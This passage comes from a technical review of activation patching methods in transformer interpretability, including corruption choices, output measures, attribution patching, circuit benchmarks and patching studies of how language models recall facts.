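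They calculate how much single swaps leave untested in an idealised case where the connection between components is linear. A cubic formula in two components has 10 coefficients, and single swaps can determine only 7 of them. With five components, single swaps determine 16 of 56 coefficients, which leaves 71.4% untested. Real connections are more complicated, and in 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single swaps always gave some evidence about every such formula. But in 171 of those runs, swapping both components together was more than ten times as sensitive to the interaction they were looking for.

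When they ran the missing test on the "Mary" circuit, changing an S-inhibition head while imposing the name mover's output, the name mover's effect on the answer typically changed by only 2.62%. They treat this as exploratory because the comparison with control heads was inconclusive. The result is compatible with the large interaction for head 9.9, which measures how that head combines with everything else in the stream at once. S-inhibition heads also act by changing what the name movers copy, and imposing the name mover's output removes that influence. So a name mover's output plausibly has a fairly stable meaning for this part of the network, even though its importance depends heavily on the other heads.

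### Ranking components by single swaps

A ranking of components by single swaps depends on the state of everything the experimenter didn't swap. A high score is reasonable evidence that a component matters in that state, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. A redundant component scores low under noising because others supply the same information, and a component that needs others to have an effect scores low under denoising. Causal tracing only denoises, so it could easily miss a component that helps recall a fact only in combination with others.

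Running both noising and denoising improves the analysis and takes little compute. Noising every head in GPT-2 small takes 146 runs per pair of prompts, including the two unmodified runs, and adding denoising brings the total to 290. The difference between a head's two scores gives its interaction. A negative interaction suggests that the head overlaps with other components, and a positive one suggests that it depends on them, although negative name movers also have positive interactions for a different reason. Averages can also hide large variation between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the variation in the denoising effect between prompts was larger than the size of its mean.

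The two scores together don't identify a head's partners. Heads 10.10 and 10.6 both have negative interactions, but only 10.6 becomes noticeably more important when the name movers are removed. Identifying partners requires removing components together, and testing every combination is impossible, since 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about $10^{43}$ subsets. Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing one group they already understood and then ranking the remaining heads again. Gong and colleagues' method does this systematically, with two extra runs per head, but someone still has to choose the first group. Automated searches that delete one component or connection at a time have the same problem, because the order of deletion can determine which of two redundant parts is kept.

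## How the choice of input, measure and approximation changes the result

Two researchers who patch the same model on the same task can disagree about which components matter because they chose different source inputs, output measures or, in a large model, ways to avoid running millions of patches. Zhang and Nanda tested the effect of the first two choices. They found that the early MLP site, the best-known result of causal tracing, nearly disappears when the corrupted prompt names a different subject instead of having noise added to the original one.

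### What each source isolates

A swap can reveal only information that differs between the source and the base. Suppose the base input is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which should give "Paris". The table shows the expected answer after a swap, depending on what the swapped component carries. "Relation" means the attribute the prompt asks for.

| Source prompt | Component carries the subject | Component carries the relation | Component carries the retrieved answer |
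|---|---|---|---|
| "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of" | Kyoto | Paris | Kyoto |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" | Paris | France | France |
| "Kinkakuji Temple is in the country of" | Kyoto | France | Japan |

The source prompt about the temple's city has the same relation as the original prompt but a different subject, so patching from it isolates the effect of the subject. But it can't distinguish a component that carries the landmark's name from one that carries the city the model has already retrieved. A source prompt that changes both the subject and the relation can, because the two possibilities would then lead to different answers.

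Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring a model with prompts that differ only slightly, because small differences narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a complete circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to compute.

The choice of corruption also affects which attention heads are detected in the task where GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Zhang and Nanda restored one head at a time and counted it as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary" and measured the logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads, which steer the model away from the repeated name, but only one of the three name movers, which copy the answer. When they instead replaced the first two names with unrelated ones, they detected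 all three name movers and no S-inhibition heads.

### Noise or a different subject

Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of prompts to compare the two main ways of corrupting a factual prompt. One pair asks which cities the Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji are in. Both prompts in a pair ask for the same relation and have the same number of tokens, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other. GPT-2 XL gives the correct answers an average probability of 49.0%. For each prompt, they either added noise to the subject, as Meng and colleagues had done, or replaced it with the subject of the other prompt in the pair. They then restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at the last subject token.

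Corrupting the input with noise produced a clear peak in the patching effect around layer 16, while substituting the subject produced a barely noticeable one. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with substitution. The contrast appeared with both probability and logit difference as the measure.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms as well as removing information. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 small, whose name mover heads give "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention on clean prompts. Substituting "Mary" for the second "John" keeps this pattern but swaps the names' roles. Adding noise to the second "John" instead splits the attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovers 49% of the logit difference after noise and 104% after a substitution. With noise,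 one of the heads that detect repeated names appears to hurt performance, although it normally helps.

This is good evidence that noise does unintended damage in that task, but only indirect evidence about factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Substituting another subject could also make the MLP peak too low, because the rest of the corrupted run then carries information about another real landmark, which counteracts the restored MLP outputs. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the peak under noise is an artifact, and noise doesn't always produce more concentrated effects. When GPT-J adds or subtracts, MLP effects are up to four times as concentrated with substituted numbers as with noise. For multiplication, the two methods give nearly the same result.

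Zhang and Nanda also compared noise and substitution on the task in which GPT-2 small completes a range of years. By logit difference, each method found five helpful heads, and three of them were the same. Noise also found three heads that seemed to hurt the answer, while substitution found none. Zhang and Nanda describe the heads found by the two methods as mostly disjoint, but their lists overlap more than this description suggests.

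The strength of the noise is also hard to set. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can give the correct answer without any patch. Substitution is therefore the better default. Noise is still useful when no similar subject has the right number of tokens. A result that holds under both methods is much more convincing than one that holds under only one.

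### Probability, logit difference and KL divergence

The same contribution to a token's logit can change its probability by very different amounts. Adding 2 to the correct token's logit raises its probability to 88% if it started at 50%, but only to 1.5% if it started at 0.2%. Measuring probability therefore exaggerates the importance of components that act when the correct token's probability is near 50%, and makes the others look unimportant.

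This affects the evidence for the last subject token. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every position in GPT-2 XL, summed the effects over all layers, and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Meng and colleagues corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer. With the same kind of corruption but logit difference as the measure, the middle subject tokens matter more than the last one. The claim that MLPs contribute mainly at the last subject token is therefore less secure than the original traces suggest.

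Measuring probability can also miss components that make the right answer less likely. If the correct name has a probability of 3% in the corrupted run, restoring a harmful head can't reduce it by more than 3 points. In the "Mary" task, one negative name mover had an effect of −2.2 points and missed the detection threshold of about −2.7, which it could have reached only by pushing the probability almost to zero. Replacing all three names with unrelated ones leaves the original answer with a probability of only 0.05%, so neither negative name mover is detectable by probability. Both are detectable by logit difference, which has no such floor.

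Some measures exaggerate small effects. In a 2023 study of arithmetic, Stolfo and colleagues divided the gain in the right answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. When the corrupted prompt uses different numbers, that probability is often tiny, so a rise from 0.1% to 1.1% counts as a gain of 1,000%. Zhang and Nanda got an extremely sharp peak with this measure and attributed it mainly to the small denominator.

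Logit difference also has a weakness, because it can rise when the wrong answer's logit falls, even if the right answer's logit doesn't rise. Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and a patch breaks the model so that both answers become equally unlikely. The difference is then 0, which counts as a recovery of 3/7, or 43%. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately. The subtraction also cancels anything that raises the logits of all the candidate answers equally, so the measure suits studies of how the model selects between names, but not of how it predicts that a name should come next.

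KL divergence compares the entire output distribution with the clean one:

$$D_{KL}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P) = \sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

The sum runs over every token $t$ in the vocabulary. KL divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so it penalises any departure from the full model, even an improvement. This is useful for judging a circuit, because leaving out the negative name movers raises the logit difference and can make an incomplete circuit look better than the full model. Conmy and colleagues proposed KL divergence in 2023 for this reason. But it also picks up changes unrelated to the task, and it doesn't reliably detect harmful heads. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first two names, the logit difference detected the two negative name movers, but probability and KL divergence missed them with both noise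 and substitution.

Once the model has run, computing several measures takes almost no extra compute. When the measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Accuracy is a sensible final check on a circuit but a poor way to search for its parts, because a component scores zero if patching it doesn't change the top answer, even if it contributes a lot.

### One layer or a window

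Restoring several layers at once makes an effect easier to see, partly because the layers' contributions add up. If five neighbouring MLPs each recover 1 percentage point of probability, restoring all five together recovers about 5 points, and the plot shows a tall peak even though no layer contributed more than its neighbours. In GPT-2 XL, the joint peaks were also well above the sums of the single-layer effects, so addition explains only part of the increase.

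Interference between layers can make the effect of restoring them together larger than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose two neighbouring MLPs each add 1 to the correct logit in the clean run and nothing in the corrupted run, and that the second cancels half of what the first adds whenever its input still contains corrupted information. Restoring only the first gives 0.5 and restoring only the second gives 1, for a sum of 1.5. Restoring both fixes the second MLP's output at its clean value, so it no longer cancels part of the first's contribution. Each MLP then adds 1, as in the clean run, and the joint effect is 2, a third larger than the sum.

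Patching a window of adjacent layers together can give strong evidence about a region even when the evidence for each individual layer is weak. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found only a weak peak when patching single layers, whichever corruption or measure they used.

### Activations the model never produces

Swapping individual coordinates between activations, like adding noise, can put a network into an unnatural state. Suppose a network's activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$. Two of them lie on its edge, at $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues prove that the only convex shape such swaps can never leave is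 a box whose sides line up with the coordinates.

Replacing an entire activation avoids this problem at the patched location, since the new vector comes from a real run. It can still create an unnatural combination, because the other positions and components keep their values from a different input.

To see how common the problem is in practice, Grant and colleagues tested three methods on language models:

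- adding the average difference between two groups of activations
- replacing activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation as a sum of a few learned features
- swapping learned directions, as in the price-tag experiment on Alpaca

One study measured the distance between the altered and natural activations with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance that points in one set must move to match the other. With all three methods, this distance exceeded the baseline between sets of natural activations. This shows that the altered states are unusual, but not that the conclusions drawn from them are wrong.

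A departure from normal activations is harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network's computation. If the next layer multiplies an activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, adding a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ doesn't change the product, because $W(h+v) = Wh$. If later layers use only the sign of some value, an unusual size doesn't matter either. But a departure that leaves the output unchanged may still invalidate a claim about what happens in an intermediate layer.

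A patch can mislead experimenters when it produces the expected output through a mechanism the network does not normally use. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three hidden units that outputs "A" if any of them is active. One unit responds to some class A inputs and another to the rest, while the third is inactive for every natural input. They add the average difference between class A and class B activations to the activations for class B inputs. The output changes to "A" for both kinds of class B input, but for one of them only the third unit is active. An experimenter who looked only at the outputs would conclude that the patch had reproduced the network's normal way of recognising class A.

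A patch can also have no effect on the answer in one context and change it in another. In an extension of the same network, the patch activates the third unit, and a context signal that is normally too weak to change the answer then produces a third answer, "C". Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing patches in varied contexts and reporting how far the altered activations are from natural ones.

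Their proposed remedy applies to swaps that the researcher trains. For each swap, they average natural activations that have the intended values of all the variables, and call the result $h_{CL}$. Training then penalises the distance between this average and the altered activation $\hat h$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat h - h_{CL}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{CL})$$

In the price-tag experiment, adding a small amount of this penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps with the predicted result. In an artificial task with ten classes, using a version of the penalty on its own reduced the distance between altered and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was 99.7% with the usual training and 99.9% with the penalty. Alignments with smaller distances also transferred better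 to classes left out of training, but the fitted slope was −0.34, so reducing the distance by 0.025 corresponds to a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy.

The remedy pulls altered activations towards an average, which can make them less like anything the network normally uses. In the small network, the average of the two natural class A activations activates none of the three units, so the network would not classify it as A. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that a patch avoids abnormal routes.

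### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Exact patching takes a separate run for each component tested. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position to test on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed for language models, estimates the effects of all these patches from two forward passes and one backward pass.

Let $\mathcal{L}(n)$ be the chosen measure of the output when a component has activation $n$ and the model otherwise runs on the base input. With $n_b$ for the component's base activation and $n_s$ for its source activation, the exact effect of a patch is $\mathcal{L}(n_s) - \mathcal{L}(n_b)$. A first-order Taylor expansion around $n_b$ gives

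$$\mathcal{L}(n_s) \approx \mathcal{L}(n_b) + (n_s - n_b)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(n_b)$$

so the estimated effect is the difference in activations times the gradient:

$$\hat I = (n_s - n_b)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(n_b)$$

The forward passes supply the activations on the two inputs. The backward pass supplies the gradients for every component at once.

The estimate is exact if the output depends linearly on the activation, but it can fail badly where the dependence is curved. Attention is a common example. If only one position's score $x$ varies, the attention it receives follows the S-shaped curve $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Suppose $x$ is 6 on the base input and 0 on the source input. The exact patch lowers the attention from 0.998 to 0.5, a change of −0.498. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the estimate is only −6 × 0.0025 = −0.015. When patching in the other direction,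 the estimate is too large, because the slope at 0 is 0.25 and 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, about three times the true change.

AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two causes of missed components: this flatness and cancellation between effects of opposite sign. Suppose a neuron's direct effect on the output is 10 and its effect through later layers is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the effect through later layers by 10%, giving −9.9, the estimated total is only 0.1, and the neuron drops far down the ranking.

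The improved method, AtP\*, has a fix for each problem. For the parts of a head that determine where it attends, it computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what follows. To counter cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. If a later layer causes the cancellation, blocking its gradient reveals the effect.

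Missed components matter more than false alarms here, because researchers can catch false alarms by checking the top candidates with exact patches. Kramár and colleagues therefore counted how many forward passes each method needed to find and verify the most important components in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching random groups of components, and AtP\* was even better at finding components that the plain version missed. In Pythia-12B, most of the improvement for attention on a factual prompt came from computing the attention weights exactly. The repeated backward passes helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

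Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective when the base and source were two unrelated snippets of text. These tests used individual neurons and parts of attention heads. The method's linear estimate may be worse for whole layers or the residual stream, where a swap makes a larger change.

Integrated gradients account for curvature by averaging the gradient at several points between the base and the source. In the attention example, the average slope at the five evenly spaced points 5.4, 4.2, 3.0, 1.8 and 0.6 is 0.083. Multiplying this by the change of −6 gives −0.498, which matches the exact patch to three decimals. The points can lie between each component's two activations or between the two sets of input embeddings. Interpolating the inputs takes less compute because the same runs provide gradients for every layer.

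### Automated circuit search and its benchmark

Automated circuit search uses scores or tests of this kind to choose connections as well as components. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, works backwards from the output. It replaces what one component sends to another with a corrupted value and removes the connection if the KL divergence rises by less than a threshold. The threshold determines the size of the circuit, so a comparison between two methods can depend on where the researcher sets it.

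Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, avoid this by testing each method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. They define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component patched. The circuit-model distance is the average of $|1 - f|$ over circuit sizes, so 0 is best. The table shows this distance for the task of choosing between two names and for simple multiple-choice questions. The last column comes from a model trained to contain a known circuit. It gives the chance that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it, so higher is better there.

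| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
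| Learned mask over connections | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Surprisingly, exact patching often does worse than its approximations. It tests each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many are removed together, but attribution patching also scores connections separately. Mueller and colleagues also ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is so slow. The small sample doesn't fully explain why exact patching scores below 0.5 on the known circuit, since random error would pull the score towards 0.5, so the ranking probably also has a systematic error.

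Integrated gradients over inputs performed best overall. Interpolating activations instead of inputs was slightly better in several cases but much worse for Llama-3.1 on easy science questions, with a distance of 0.30 against 0.11. The comparison does not include ACDC or AtP\*. Exact patching of separate connections is not a substitute for ACDC, because ACDC keeps its earlier deletions in place as it tests each connection.

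The benchmark's other measure, the circuit performance ratio, averages $f$ itself, so circuits score higher if they favour the right answer more strongly than the model does. An exact copy of the model would score 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on the benchmark, in which one team combined three attribution methods with a learned pruning method. On the names task in GPT-2 small, this raised the ratio from 1.85, for integrated gradients over inputs, to 2.43, while the distance stayed at 0.03. The combined method therefore found circuits that do the task better but don't match the model more closely.

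Another team kept connections whose scores had the same sign across repeated samples of the training data. This produced some of the smallest distances in the competition, such as 0.01 for Qwen-2.5 on the names task. For Llama-3.1 on multiple choice, however, the distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching.

Newer methods still use the benchmark. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the ordinary gradient with a modified one, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trains the importance scores instead of calculating them from a formula. The trained scores differ from those of older methods mainly for MLPs, the components that matter most to the dispute over factual recall.

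## How transformers recall facts, according to patching studies

GPT-style models complete "The Colosseum is in the country of" with "Italy". Meng and colleagues hypothesized that MLPs retrieve information about the Colosseum at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. This doesn't explain why the MLPs would retrieve Italy rather than Rome or gladiators, since the name's last token has no access to the word "country", which comes after it. Later studies examined how the model selects one fact out of many, and whether attention only copies the answer or also does part of the recall.

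### Three steps from "Colosseum" to "Italy"

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 facts each that the models complete correctly. They describe recall in three steps, which for this prompt would go as follows:

1. Early MLPs add many facts about the Colosseum to the state at the last token of its name.
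2. The words after the name pass the relation, here "country", to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads at the last token use the relation to extract "Italy" from the state at the name.

For the first step, they converted the state at the last subject token into word scores and took the 50 highest-scoring words. For Iron Man, GPT-2 XL's list included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". They then counted how many of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with about 4% for the average embedding of the name's tokens. Setting the outputs of ten early MLPs to zero cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

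This is good evidence that the MLPs put the information there. But the word count, like a probe, doesn't show which of those words the model later uses.

For the third step, they converted each attention layer's output at the last token into word scores. In 68.2% of GPT-2 XL's prompts, at least one attention layer's highest-scoring word was the model's final answer. The figure for MLPs was 31.3%. When attention produced the answer, that word ranked about 1,000th on average in the state at the subject, so the heads were doing more than copying the top word from that state.

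Some facts may be stored in the attention weights. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of some head linked a token of the subject's name directly to the answer. This test is rough because it applies the head to raw token embeddings rather than the enriched states the head normally receives. But it is evidence against MLPs doing all the recall.

### Blocking a connection and swapping a value

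Information about the relation seems to reach the last token before information about the subject does. The evidence comes from attention knockout, in which Geva and colleagues set the attention scores between the last token and some earlier tokens to minus infinity, so that the last token could not attend to them. They did this for nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers.

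This experiment blocks a direct connection without inserting values from another prompt. It shows that the model needs the connection in those layers, but not what information passes along it. Swapping in a value from a prompt about another landmark could test what that information is. Causal tracing can show that a state is enough to restore the answer, but not when other tokens use that state.

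Blocking one of a token's attention connections also strengthens the others, because the weights have to sum to 1. If the last token gives 0.5 of its attention to the subject, 0.3 to the relation and 0.2 to itself, blocking the subject raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. This shift could cause part of the damage to the prediction. Information about the subject can also still reach the last token indirectly, because a word between them may have picked it up in an earlier layer. Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at once partly to limit this indirect flow.

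One of their experiments is a form of activation patching in which both activations come from the same prompt. They took the subject's state from an early layer, such as layer 5, and fed it to the attention in a later layer. This cut the rate at which attention produced the answer by up to half. Doing the same with early states of the other words did less damage. If early states failed only because their format was unfamiliar to the later layer, the damage should have been just as bad. So the layers in between probably add something about the subject that attention needs.

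### Assembling a name

In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied factual recall through a deliberately narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays. To do this for Michael Jordan, a model must first combine two tokens that each appear in many other people's names. In the team's account, early attention layers combine the parts of the name at its last token, and MLPs then look up the sport. The team isolated five MLP layers that could recall the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes, but mostly failed to explain how those layers did it.

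This extra step could also account for the large effects of early attention that Choe and colleagues found in Qwen models.

### Several partial contributions

Geva and colleagues describe the last token as a query that picks out the right attribute. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a less selective process in Pythia-2.8b, using 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations. They measured how much each component at the last token adds directly to each word's logit, and split each attention head's contribution by the tokens it came from. Four kinds of component favour the right answer:

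- Subject heads attend to the Colosseum and raise words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads attend to "country" and raise the names of many countries.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do some of each.
- MLPs at the last token also raise many countries, with no preference for the right one.

Only "Italy" gets support from both the subject and the relation. As an invented example, suppose the subject heads add 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 1.5 to "Italy", "Albania" and "Spain". "Italy" then scores highest with 3.5, followed by "Rome" with 2 and the other countries with 1.5, even though neither group of heads favors "Italy" over its other candidates. The model's real output for this prompt also mixed candidates from both groups, ranking "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third.

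Subject heads also contribute facts unrelated to the requested relation. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises the logit for "basketball", which a strict query for the country would leave out. However, some subject heads attend to different positions depending on the relation, so there is probably some selection as well.

Most of this evidence comes from reading contributions in an unmodified run, which doesn't show how much the model's output depends on each one. Chughtai and colleagues did patch the top relation heads, and performance did not fall on average, which supports their claim that those heads don't depend on the subject. They didn't estimate how much each mechanism matters. They separate subject, relation and mixed heads using a ten-to-one ratio between contributions, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. They found all three types in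 GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models.

They also suggest a partial explanation for the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". A head that maps the Colosseum to Italy gives the model no way to recall the Colosseum when given Italy. The explanation is plausible, though they call their evidence indirect.

### Locking the subject's state

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) used a new patching procedure to test how many layers the lookup itself needs. They ran it on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model. Their main example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German".

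The first operation, "lock", finds the point at which the model can stop processing the name. The experimenter takes the state at the name's tokens after layer $\ell$ and copies it into every later layer, so those layers can't develop it any further. The other tokens continue as usual and can still draw on the frozen state. The earliest layer where this leaves the answer unchanged is

$$\ell_{\text{attr}} = \min\{\ell : M(P \mid \text{lock}_\ell) = M(P)\}$$

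where $M(P)$ is the model's answer to prompt $P$. In the Merkel example, locking too early gives a useless word such as "The", and layer 9 is the first that gives "German".

### Isolating a path

The second operation, "isolate", tests whether the model can do without some of the layers before that point. It needs a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which gives "English". The experimenter proposes a path of layers, say 4 and 8, and passes Merkel's state directly from one to the next. All the layers in between get Gates's activations:

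| Layer | Input at the name's tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Bill Gates's activations |
| 4 | Angela Merkel's token embeddings |
| 5 to 7 | Bill Gates's activations |
| 8 | What layer 4 has just computed |
| 9 and above | The normal output of the layer below |

If the model still answers "German", it can do so without processing Merkel's name in the skipped layers. Filling those layers with Gates's activations also prevents them from passing information about Merkel to later tokens.

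Testing every subset of layers would take too many runs, so Hochman and colleagues use a greedy search that makes the longest possible jump each time. In their example, sending Merkel's embeddings straight to layer 5 wrongly gives "English", so the first jump is to layer 4, the highest layer that works. From there, the longest successful jump is to layer 8. Each jump has to succeed both with the later layers running normally and with the name's state locked after layer $\ell_{\text{attr}}$. The search ends when it reaches that layer, or earlier if locking the state already gives the right answer.

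The resulting path is minimal in the sense that no layer can be removed from it. A shorter path through other layers may still exist, because the greedy search never revisits an earlier choice.

A second search that did not require the path to end by $\ell_{\text{attr}}$ found a different path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen.

| | Llama, first path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, first path | Qwen, alternative |
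|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average last layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Average length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Average layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Paths that also need an earlier layer to inform later tokens | 50.1% | 80.6% | 63.8% | 82.4% |

Both models clearly use several layers to look up a fact. The claim that the paths jump around is weaker for Llama. With layers numbered from zero, its average first path uses about 4.9 of the first 5.6 layers, and only 33.1% of these paths skip any layer at all. In Qwen, 78.6% do. The large gaps are mostly in the alternative paths. (The lengths and last layers reproduce the number of skipped layers in the first three columns, but for Qwen's alternatives they imply 9.6 instead of 10.4.)

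The state at the end of a path is often not enough to produce the right answer. When Hochman and colleagues inserted it into all the later layers and gave the earlier ones Gates's activations, the answer was wrong for 44.5% of first paths in Llama and 56.1% in Qwen. Interference from Gates's activations could explain some of these failures, but inserting Merkel's final state into every layer, with nothing left from Gates, also failed 37.0% of the time in Llama and 62.7% in Qwen. This fits the finding that many paths need an earlier layer to pass information to the later tokens, so recall sometimes begins before any one state at the name is complete.

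The researchers also joined the start of one path to the end of the other. At least one such hybrid worked for 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. This suggests that the layers are partly interchangeable, which could help explain why edits succeed in layers far from those that tracing identifies.

### Does the model normally take these paths?

A successful path shows that the model can recall the fact this way. In a normal run, every layer processes the name, and layer 8 gets the output of layer 7 rather than layer 4. The skipped layers may contribute a lot to the usual answer even though the model can recall the fact without them. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty for the deeper paths, which they say might be leftovers from training. The same uncertainty applies to the first paths, which they describe as the ones the model naturally uses.

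In Llama, the first paths end at layer 4.61 on average, close to layer 4, where *Moir* reports that causal tracing peaks in the same model. Locking and tracing are different interventions, so their agreement gives some support for the general depth of the lookup, though less for the exact list of layers.

The location of the alternative paths depends heavily on what the experimenter puts in the skipped layers. In a control experiment, Hochman and colleagues filled these layers with the latest state of Merkel's own name instead of Gates's activations. Path lengths barely changed, but the average layer where the alternative paths ended rose from 13.93 to 17.73 in Llama and from 18.06 to 20.87 in Qwen. This shift suggests that the paths aren't fixed backup routes in the model. The number of layers needed is a more reliable result than the location of the paths.

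The search also checks only whether the top answer stays the same. If skipping a layer lowered the probability of "German" from 90% to 40% but "German" still ranked first, the search would count that layer as unnecessary. A more direct test would replace the contribution of a single layer, on or off the path, without intervening elsewhere in the run, and compare the drops in the answer's logit. Even then, a small drop might only mean that other layers had compensated, as backup heads do.

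Word order complicates the comparison with Geva and colleagues. Most of Hochman and colleagues' prompts state the relation before the name, so in the Merkel prompt the name's tokens can attend to "mother tongue". The model could look up just her language at those tokens, without collecting other facts about her. It can't do this in the Colosseum prompt, because "country" comes after the name. Hochman and colleagues found no strong effect of word order, but they had few prompts with the name first.

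### A search for one decisive layer

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) reports that no single layer is decisive. Marín appends either the right or the wrong answer to a question, then copies the residual stream at one layer from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong one. In LLaMA-2 13B, patching recovered almost none of the right answer's logit at any layer. In Mistral 7B, recovery averaged 0.32 on the hardest questions, with a standard deviation of 0.96. In StableLM-2 1.6B, recovery was about 1 at every layer, including the first, and reached 1.38 on some questions. Marín attributes this last result to a fault in the patching code and excludes it.

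The near-zero results are suspicious too. The two runs differ only in their last token, and activations at earlier positions can't depend on it. Replacing the whole residual stream at that token should make the rest of the run identical to the one with the right answer, so recovery should be exactly 1 at every layer. The input to the first layer is the appended answer itself, so a valid swap can recover the answer there, contrary to Marín's argument. Values above 1 point to an error in StableLM-2, but values near 0 suggest that the swap in LLaMA-2 was not applied where intended. This experiment is therefore very weak evidence about where models recall facts. The multi-layer paths in Llama and Qwen and the small effect of restoring one MLP in GPT-2 XL are better evidence against a single decisive layer.

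### Models with a different design

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) asked whether the effect of restoring such a layer comes from a single expert. They added noise to the subject and restored outputs at the last token of the prompt. For each model, they used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, and another 128 to test them.

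In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts at a time, restoring the combined output of layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90. Restoring the contribution of a single expert raised it by 0.46, or 51.4% as much. Patching in the same expert's contribution from an unrelated fact had almost no effect, so the restored contribution carries information specific to the fact. However, the right answer never became the model's top prediction.

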